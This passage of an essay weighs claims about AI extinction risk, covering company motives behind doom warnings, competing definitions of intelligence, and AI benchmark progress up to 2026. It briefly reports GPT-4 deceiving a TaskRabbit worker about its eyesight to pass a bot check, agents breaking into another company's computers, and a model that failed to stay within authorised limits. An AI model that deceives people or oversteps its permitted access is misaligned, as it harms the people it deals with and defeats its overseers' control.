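Bender holds that warnings of doom are a kind of hype, since software that could take over the world "must be something amazing". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that a warning can be sincere and still help a company that hopes to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation, because AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle a customer's emails.

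One much-repeated story gives this some support. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would help it pass a test that keeps bots off websites. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment. The omission made the model look more independent than it was. Brookings, though trying to calm its readers, repeated the story and said the researchers had given the model no guidance.

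It is less clear whether such stories sell anything. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies do not seem to use apocalyptic stories in their paid advertising. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy firms usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a firm that wants to avoid regulation. Fear may still work better on investors, who are buying a share of future power, than on people choosing office software.

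Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a warning. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) discusses press reports that a leaked copy mentions "existential risks to humanity", and offers three explanations. The company may have thought it prudent to acknowledge a fear its chief executive had voiced, it may have been "doom-bragging", or it may have hoped to distract from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. The first seems most likely, because companies routinely use a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, partly so that investors can't sue them later for having kept quiet.

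### Costly restraint and the shaping of rules

OpenAI has accepted expensive delays that a company using its warnings only as advertising would have little reason to accept. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. Channel 4 News' *The race to control AI* observes that AI companies have taken in colossal investment by promising profits that have yet to appear, and that they have to deliver.

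These decisions count against the view that the companies' concern about safety is entirely insincere. They are much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI fears extinction. The company would have legal and commercial reasons for them anyway, since its agents had just broken into another company's computers and a model that ignores its limits is a bad product. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, but he too said that companies should hold back a product that "is not safe enough". The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence of what insiders believe, since it came from staff and not from a marketing department. But Jacobin's essay already grants that the insiders mean what they say.

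Critics can also answer that restraint is profitable if it persuades legislators to leave the industry alone. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, warns in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) against companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". El Louadi thinks the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law. According to Channel 4 News, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead suspected a plot to squash smaller AI companies.

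It matters which motive a critic suspects. If companies want to forestall law, we should expect them to offer promises and resist statutes. OpenAI's November proposal, under which laboratories would agree on limits among themselves, is open to that suspicion. Amodei's request for legislation fits it badly, but fits quite well with the suspicion that companies want rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Critics risk holding a theory that no evidence could count against if they call a company greedy when it refuses rules, accuse it of capturing the regulator when it asks for them, and say it is polishing its image when it slows down. A fairer test is whether a company supports rules that outsiders enforce and that burden it at least as much as they burden its rivals.

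### What a motive can and cannot show

A warning can be true even when the speaker has a commercial motive for giving it, but the motive affects how much we should believe on the speaker's word alone.

Suppose that you give some danger a 5 per cent chance of being real. You think that a company would warn you 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing a warning, you should put the chance at

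(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30 per cent.

Suppose warnings are good for business, so that the company would issue one 40 per cent of the time even if there were no danger. The same calculation then puts the probability of danger at about 10 per cent. If the company would be equally likely to warn you either way, its warning is not evidence either way, and the probability returns to 5 per cent. It would fall below 5 per cent only if companies warned *more* often when there was no danger than when there was. The argument from commercial interest can therefore cancel an insider's testimony, but it is not evidence of safety.

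AI companies' motives have no effect on reasoning that outsiders can check for themselves. Omohundro and Bostrom published their arguments about self-preservation in 2008 and 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Motives matter far more for evidence that only the companies hold, such as internal test results, which is a good reason to want evaluators the companies do not control.

We should make the same allowance for self-interest when people play the danger down. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* notes that the investor Peter Thiel, who warned early against overregulating AI out of fear, has money in several AI companies. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, though it says the findings are the authors' own.

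### Who counts as an expert

Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly questioned where the September warnings came from. He says they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Bender has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends listening to the warnings against an editorial in the journal Nature that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about AI. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the firm that made the boosters had argued against the launch for hours, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000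 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. Price concedes that the AI debate has major figures on both sides, but he thinks those who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable. Its example is the Manhattan Project, where scientists took seriously the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did the physics, and found that it could not happen. Price could agree with this, since his principle is about when to investigate a danger, not what the investigation will find. But nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

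The engineers in the Challenger comparison were experts on the part that failed, but an AI researcher who predicts extinction is usually talking about pathogens, weapons or power grids as well as about models. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) says that Jacob Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, but it also warns against dismissing them reflexively.

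The critics' expertise is limited in the same way. A linguist may know a lot about how chatbots produce text without knowing whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Assessing the claim that AI will cause extinction requires knowledge of machine learning, epidemiology, security engineering and how companies behave. Geoffrey Hinton, whose scientific standing neither side questions, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable". He added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

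## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many mechanisms

Estimating the danger from machines more intelligent than people requires some idea of what "more intelligent" means. In the programmer-centred account, intelligence is measured success at tasks or goals, whatever mechanism produces it. The cognitive-science account treats intelligence as a set of particular mechanisms, each good for some things and useless for others because of the body, surroundings and history that shaped it.

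If the programmer-centred account is right, a machine can be more intelligent than any person in much the way a car can be faster. But on the cognitive-science account, comparing their intelligence may make as little sense as asking whether a hammer is more of a tool than a saw.

### A definition by results

IQ can't be used to compare a superintelligent machine with people, because an IQ score only measures how someone ranks among other people. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 77 billion would score above 200. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so giving a machine a score of 1,000 would not rank it against anyone.

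Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an absolute measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some seventy informal definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a number:

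Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which they describe only as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment.
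- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, and Υ is the total.

In one of their example environments, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, while a guess of none or of two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins were biased, a good agent would notice and change its guess.

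The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra binary digit in its program. Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because intelligent reasoners do. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next, but 58 would be scored as wrong on an IQ test.

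The formula does not refer to humans, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that the definition places no restrictions on what goes on inside the machine. If a machine's Υ were higher than every person's, it would be more intelligent than any human in a precise sense. That may not be the sense we care about, as an invented example with only three environments shows.

| Environment | K | Weight | Person's V | Machine's V |
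|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Less simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Complicated | 5 | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The machine has the higher total even though it does very badly in the complicated environment. If all three environments counted equally, the person would have the higher total, 2.3 to 1.9. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that this kind of weighting counts very simple problems very heavily. A war or an economy would presumably take a long program to reproduce, so an agent could be much better than us at both and its Υ would barely rise.

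K also depends on which programming language we use to write the programs, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion that we might choose the simplest possible reference machine. No program can compute K in general, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) counts as a major limitation. We therefore cannot use the formula to score GPT-6 or any other real system, though it does show that a single scale of intelligence is conceivable.

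### Pinker's objection to general intelligence

In the essay that opens *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. This is very close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they add up an agent's results across environments, and Pinker thinks the results can't sensibly be added. A basketball strategy may be clever if you want to win and stupid if you want to throw the game, or clever under professional rules and stupid under college rules. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that we should expect better and better gadgets instead of a superintelligence.

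The mathematics partly supports him. If two agents ever behave differently, we can invent an environment that rewards one and punishes the other. No agent can beat every other agent in every environment, so any overall ranking depends on how we weight the environments.

The basketball example, however, shows only that we can't call a *strategy* intelligent without knowing the goal. A skilled player who wanted to throw a game could still do it more convincingly than a beginner, and would adapt to college rules fairly quickly. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure this sort of flexibility. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

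Pinker also emphasises that people and language models learn differently. He estimated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk fairly well after three years. Children need social contact to learn, and hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up spoken language from television. These differences are good reasons to doubt that GPT-3 works like a human mind, but they are not reasons to think that it will perform worse, because, as Pinker accepts, a machine can equal or exceed a natural system while working differently, as an aeroplane does.

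### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) gives a fuller version of the cognitive-science account. She blames four mistakes about intelligence for AI researchers' repeated confident predictions and disappointments.

One mistake, Mitchell argues, is to assume that narrow skill lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every narrow success brings us closer to the general kind. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

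Another mistake is to assume that machines find the same things easy or hard as we do. Computers could play chess well long before they could navigate a crowded pavement. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, since perception and movement have evolved over a billion years and deliberate reasoning has had very little time to evolve. We don't notice how difficult seeing and walking are because we are so good at them.

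The third fallacy she describes is taking the names of things too literally. She extends Drew McDermott's complaint about labels such as "UNDERSTAND" to the names of tests. A program that beats paid human volunteers on a "reading comprehension" dataset may have found statistical shortcuts to the right answers without acquiring the skill the dataset is named after, yet newspapers report that computers now read better than people.

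The last fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, and that thinking could in principle go on without a body. Mitchell says almost all AI work has assumed this. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a five-fallacy version of her argument, warns against dismissing features of human minds as design quirks, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

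Language models have no bodies in the ordinary sense, yet they write software and help to break into computer networks. This is evidence against the view that intelligence needs a body. If that view were right, a disembodied program could never have more than fragments of intelligence, and there would be much less reason to fear superintelligence. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Wright tells his interviewer, Mounk, that the founders of AI in 1956 expected to describe human thought precisely and then build it into machines. Engineers turned out not to need that description. Wright thinks the resulting models nevertheless perform the core functions of a human mind, so training may have rediscovered some of our mechanisms without anyone understanding them.

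The other three fallacies are sound warnings against drawing conclusions too quickly, but they do not imply that a machine could never outperform people in every area. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Mitchell still believes AI does not think or reason as people do, and that she is looking for better ways to measure what it can do. Someone who fears superintelligence could agree with her on both points.

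### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted to Pinker that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, and offered an example instead. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen, all working with thousands of copies of themselves. If thinking is computation, as both Pinker and Aaronson believe, such a system is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

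Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker argued that a machine that produced this advice in seconds would not strike us as superintelligent. He added that speed is of limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possibilities to search, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

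Aaronson called this a "switcheroo" because the imagined machine already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and speed multiplies what that talent produces. Aaronson is right, though Pinker also raised a separate difficulty, that experiments would slow a fast thinker down.

A fast Einstein would have the same uneven profile as the slow one, with the same brilliance at physics and the same politics. We can see that it would far surpass every human physicist without placing it on a general scale of intelligence. The example therefore gives Aaronson a clear case of superhuman ability, but Pinker can still say that it is ability at something in particular.

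The argument resumed in July, when a friend of Aaronson's pointed out that Pinker defends the general factor, *g*, the statistical dimension that captures much of the correlation among people's scores on different mental tests, and asked why *g* couldn't continue beyond the human range. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker answers that *g* is "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work, and imagining an enormous score doesn't help anyone build a super-athlete. If high marks on IQ tests were enough, he says, superintelligence arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

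He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which we could define and would recognise if we saw them, but which come from human imagination and are unlikely to all exist in one physical system. Aaronson replied that if we could recognise a superintelligence, the concept makes sense, and the remaining question is whether one can exist. He saw no reason to think that the human brain is near the limit, since it had to fit through the birth canal, run on very little energy and handle problems very different from algebraic number theory. This is a good argument that abilities beyond ours are possible, but it does not show whether those abilities come together or have to be built one by one. The evidence about general factors bears on that question.

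### General factors in people and other animals

Researchers find *g* by giving a varied set of mental tests to many people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look unrelated. The intelligence researcher Richard Haier says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Richard Haier* that any set of mental tests will work, and he denies that the result is a statistical artefact.

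Pinker agrees that *g* is real. He thinks it sums up many things that make a brain efficient, such as cortical thickness and the speed of nerve signals. On this view, *g* does not explain how a brain works, just as a car's horsepower does not explain how the car moves. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to him that debates about *g* may have primed people to imagine intelligence as a single scale that covers all species and machines. That may explain the idea's appeal, but such a scale could still exist.

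In his 2026 letter to Pinker, Alexander argues that the concept of general intelligence applies beyond humans. He cites studies that found a structure like *g* in the abilities of rats, work on primates by Reader, Hager and Laland, and a study by MacLean and colleagues that extended a similar finding to birds. He adds that a species' general ability may depend on little more than how many neurons it has.

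The animal evidence would make it harder to dismiss *g* as a peculiarity of human schooling, but it combines two kinds of finding. A general factor within a species means that a rat that is good at one task tends to be good at others. A general factor across species means that some kinds of animal do better overall than others, which could be true even if individuals within each species showed no such pattern. The comparison across species is more relevant to superintelligence, which would be a new kind of system, but it is also harder to make fairly. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a researcher who used only visual puzzles would underestimate them.

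### What one component explains about language models

Alexander's most direct evidence concerns AI itself. He writes that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark". His source, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), supports a narrower claim. They compared the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores along which the models differ most. The first component was a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The first three together explained about 97 per cent.

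For example, suppose that models typically score about 20 points above or below the average on a benchmark. If we guess the average for every model, our typical error is about 20 points. If we know a model's position on the first component, our typical error falls to about 9 points. Variance is the square of this error, and 9² is about a fifth of 20², so the first component explains the other four-fifths of the variance. Three components would reduce the error to about 3.5 points. These figures describe the fit across all the benchmarks, and a particular benchmark could fit much worse.

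This is a strong pattern, since the first component would explain only about an eighth of the variation if the eight benchmarks were unrelated. But we cannot tell from this figure why the scores correlate, and one likely reason is that the models differ hugely in the resources that went into them. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. If we tested toddlers, ten-year-olds and adults together, height, vocabulary and running speed would also correlate strongly because all three increase with age, but we could not conclude that the same mechanism produces them.

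A large first component does not require a single general mechanism, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out about human test scores in 1916. Suppose that a mind consists of 100 unrelated mechanisms, that each of eight tests draws on a random 77 of them, and that each score is the sum of how well those 77 work. Any two tests will share about 59 mechanisms, so their scores will correlate at about 0.77, and the first component will explain about 80 per cent of the variance. One quantity can therefore summarise the results of many mechanisms, so the two accounts of intelligence are less opposed than Pinker and Alexander make them sound.

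Alexander can accept most of this. He already thinks an AI's intelligence depends mainly on its size and the amount of its training data, so he too explains the correlation by a shared resource. On that explanation, the correlation will last as long as developers keep improving everything at once. Ruan and colleagues mainly studied models that had received only their initial training on text, although they report similar results for a set of further-trained models that included GPT-4. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which could improve models more in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, than in others.

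Mitchell's warning about the names of tests applies here too. None of the eight benchmarks tested whether a model could persuade a hostile stranger, or keep to a plan for a month while circumstances changed. Other researchers got somewhat different results with other collections of tests. Ruan and colleagues cite one analysis in which a single factor explained 85 per cent of performance, and another that needed three factors to explain 82 per cent.

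"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, using the relationship between benchmark scores and agent performance in models weaker than GPT-3.5. Simple tests can therefore help predict performance on more complicated work. But programming ability mattered most in this prediction, which suggests that a model's particular strengths still matter a lot.

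### What a single score leaves out

Alexander also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Roughly, the method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the recorded scores. Models can then be compared even if they never took the same tests. But the method assumes that one number per model is enough, so the index is evidence for a single ability only to the extent that it predicts scores used in neither the index nor the training.

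Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that linear increases in intelligence bring enormous economic value. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that these statements assume equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown. The objection is serious for anyone who predicts the date of superintelligence by extending a straight line through past models. It does much less harm to the simpler claim that one system is better than another, which requires only a ranking. We can rank chess players without knowing whether the gap between the first and second equals the gap between the second and third.

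Even the ranking of AI systems can be unclear when their abilities are uneven. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old math problem. It also describes a test by Hector Zenil of King's College London that measures how well a system abstracts the key features of data and predicts whatever is not random. Some newer models did worse on this test than older ones. Alexander claims that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way". That may be nearly true over such a long interval, but Zenil's results suggest that a new model need not be better in every way than the one before it.

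Alexander argues that even if an AI's abilities are uneven, a system that keeps improving will eventually surpass us at its weakest subjects too. This follows only if it keeps improving at those subjects. Suppose the best human scores 100 at everything and an AI scores 150 at mathematics but 40 at managing a long project. If its project score rises by 10 points a year, it will match the best human in six years. If that score levels off at 70, it never will, however good its mathematics becomes. The general factor is a reason to expect weak subjects to improve along with strong ones, but we cannot be sure of this for any subject nobody has measured.

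### The supersized machine

Alexander thinks the objection to "more intelligent" would sound absurd if we applied it to size. He borrows the point from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody that claims to prove, with seven arguments, that no machine could be larger than a human. We can tell that a cruise ship is larger than a person without a theory of size, even though "larger" is ambiguous in other cases. A snake can be longer than a person but only a few inches high, and it is hard to say whether a short, fat man is larger than a tall, thin one.

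The parody refutes the claim that a concept with unclear cases has no clear ones. Pinker came close to that claim in June 2022, when he called general intelligence meaningless. In July he said that we could recognise a superintelligence but are not going to meet one. The parody does not refute this later claim, because people have already built cruise ships but have not built a superintelligence.

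The ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger however we weight those measurements. Similarly, if a machine beat us at every task we cared about, we could call it more intelligent without using Υ, *g* or any other single scale. If it beat us at most tasks but failed badly at a few, whether it was more intelligent would depend on which tasks those were and how much weight we gave them.

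### How much the argument for danger needs

The argument that a superintelligence could defeat us requires a system, or a group of systems, to be better than people at the abilities that decide a conflict, whether or not intelligence is one quantity. Dung's list of planning, persuasion, hacking and science is a reasonable guess at what those abilities include. Aaronson made much the same point when he asked Pinker what happens once machines do "everything important" better than we do.

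Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of gadgets is therefore less reassuring than he suggests. Separate gadgets for hacking, persuasion and planning might together be as dangerous as one general mind, provided that something could coordinate them. But the abilities that matter have to be present in the same system or team at the same time, so a high score alone does not show that a system is dangerous. A system that proved theorems brilliantly but could not anticipate how people would react to it might lose a conflict with them.

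Some versions of the argument depend more on a general factor of intelligence. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, starts with a machine that is good at designing machines. If abilities rise together, each new machine will also be better at persuasion and strategy, without anyone intending it. If abilities are largely separate, the machines might keep getting better at designing AI but stay mediocre at everything else, at least until someone trained them in other skills.

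Whether intelligence has a general factor also affects what engineers can do about the danger. If abilities are separable, a company might build an AI that is superb at medical research but bad at deceiving people, which it could not do if the abilities come as a package. The sceptic's view that intelligence is many mechanisms therefore offers the better prospect of safe and useful AI, but only if companies choose to leave the dangerous skills out. They have a reason not to, because an agent that can do any job is worth more to them than one that can do a few.

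### Evidence that would settle it

Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence". If Pinker prefers to reserve it for mechanisms and Alexander prefers to use it for results, no experiment will show that either is wrong. But they also disagree about whether the abilities of AI systems will keep rising together, which can be tested.

We should first find out how much of the correlation remains among models trained with similar amounts of computation and data, just as we might test adults of the same age instead of mixing them with toddlers. If the general component shrank to almost nothing, we would know that it mainly reflected differences in computation and data.

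Researchers could also train several copies of a model, each intensively on a single skill such as hacking or negotiation, and then test every copy on the full range of skills. Gains in untrained skills would be evidence for a common ability, and their absence would point to separate mechanisms. The results might differ between skills, which would help show which dangerous abilities can develop without being trained directly.

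The tests need to cover the abilities that matter in a conflict, especially long-term planning and dealing with people who are trying to resist. Researchers should choose the tests before seeing the scores and keep them out of the training data. Ruan and colleagues set a good example by registering their fitted formulas in advance and promising to check them against later models. If a general score predicted performance on these tests for systems well above the human level, Pinker's pentathlon comparison would be much weaker. If one of the decisive abilities did not improve over several generations of models while the others did, Alexander could no longer assume that it would catch up.

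## What progress from 2022 to 2026 shows about current methods

Years before the results came in, Pinker, Alexander and Gary Marcus all made claims about what language models could or could not do, so we can check those claims.

### Predictions from 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums a small child can do, such as giving the total when someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do this sum. That year Pinker also noted that chatbots could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

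Alexander is judging a debate he took part in, and he chose which remarks to quote. But IT之家 reported that Pinker has since admitted he underestimated language models, so the result is hardly in dispute. Marcus described GPT-3 accurately, but he was wrong to infer that the next model would make the same mistakes.

It is less clear why Alexander was right. He credited size and training data. Developers made the models larger, but they also added training on human feedback, reinforcement learning and tools, and nobody has tested whether size alone would have produced the same progress. Published examples also make poor tests, because the trophy problem and its answer can end up in the next model's training text. That might explain a later model's success on the trophy problem, but it can't explain how later models solved much harder ones.

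### Unfamiliar games and difficult mathematics

Marcus's deeper complaint was that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike those in their training. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) designed *ARC-AGI-3* to test for a similar weakness. A system has to work out the rules and aim of small game-like environments by trial and error, without instructions. People can solve all the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

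Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the surrounding program that gives an agent its text and tools. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. By that measure, progress over the six months was from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent. The higher score came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. The gap between the two scores does not show progress over time, but it suggests that many of Astra's failures on the standard harness had more to do with what text the harness kept available to the model than with an inability to work out the games.

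Sceptics can fairly say that developers had six months to train their systems on similar games. A system that needs this training is less general than its score suggests. Even so, anyone who thought in March that current methods could not cope with unfamiliar rules has to explain a large change in a short time.

Results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, need more careful interpretation because the test changed. When Tier 4, its hardest level, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. By then, Epoch had corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems. Some of the rise could therefore come from better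 answer keys. But even if Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, and the 2025 model had correctly solved every faulty problem but been marked wrong, its true score would still have been under 50 per cent.

Faulty benchmarks can make AI models look worse or better than they are. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to repair real software, and tests then check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. We cannot simply subtract one error from the other, so the benchmark is now weak evidence for either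 side.

### How long a task a system can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

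METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released 29 months later. METR later found a modelling problem that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter, but even after the largest correction, GPT-5's horizon is almost 50 times GPT-4's. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours".

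METR stopped there because it had too few long tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, it needs many tasks long enough for the agent to fail. Without them, horizons of 20 and 60 hours fit the data almost equally well. The figure for Mythos is therefore a lower bound, and we can't use it to tell whether progress since then has sped up or slowed down.

A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a system can reliably do two days' work. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. So errors still accumulate over long tasks, as Yann LeCun argued.

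### Research without an answer key

METR's tasks come with a way of scoring the result, but much valuable work does not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

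One would expect this failure if training by reward worked best where a program can check the answer, since no program can check whether an experiment answers the question. But there were only two papers, the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, and stronger models have appeared since.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the time horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes while scores elsewhere rose sharply. Fifteen minutes is less than a sixtieth of METR's figure for Mythos. The two figures come from different kinds of work, and real research involves vague aims, unfamiliar code and colleagues who change their minds.

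Naam's figure is the best evidence for a plateau, but it is one person's interpretation of tasks from a single company. If researchers gave their agents harder work as the models improved, the horizon could stay flat while ability rose. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same tasks.

### From Erdős's problems to the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematics is nearly the opposite of such research, because software can check a complete proof, but it is also where the claims have been most extravagant. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that in October 2024 Meta's system for finding functions that prove a changing system stable succeeded on 10.1 per cent of randomly generated problems, against 2.1 per cent for earlier algorithms, and needed a lot of human help. A year later OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the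 mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had in fact found overlooked solutions on the internet, as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains. Ten days after that, a system from the company Harmonic proved the easier of two versions of an Erdős problem that had been open for more than thirty years.

After those episodes, it was reasonable to distrust the next announcement. But Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who had helped explain why the second Erdős result was easy, also told Live Science that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, including a few high-profile ones. His prediction turned out to be too cautious about the high-profile conjectures.

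On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes said these problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*.

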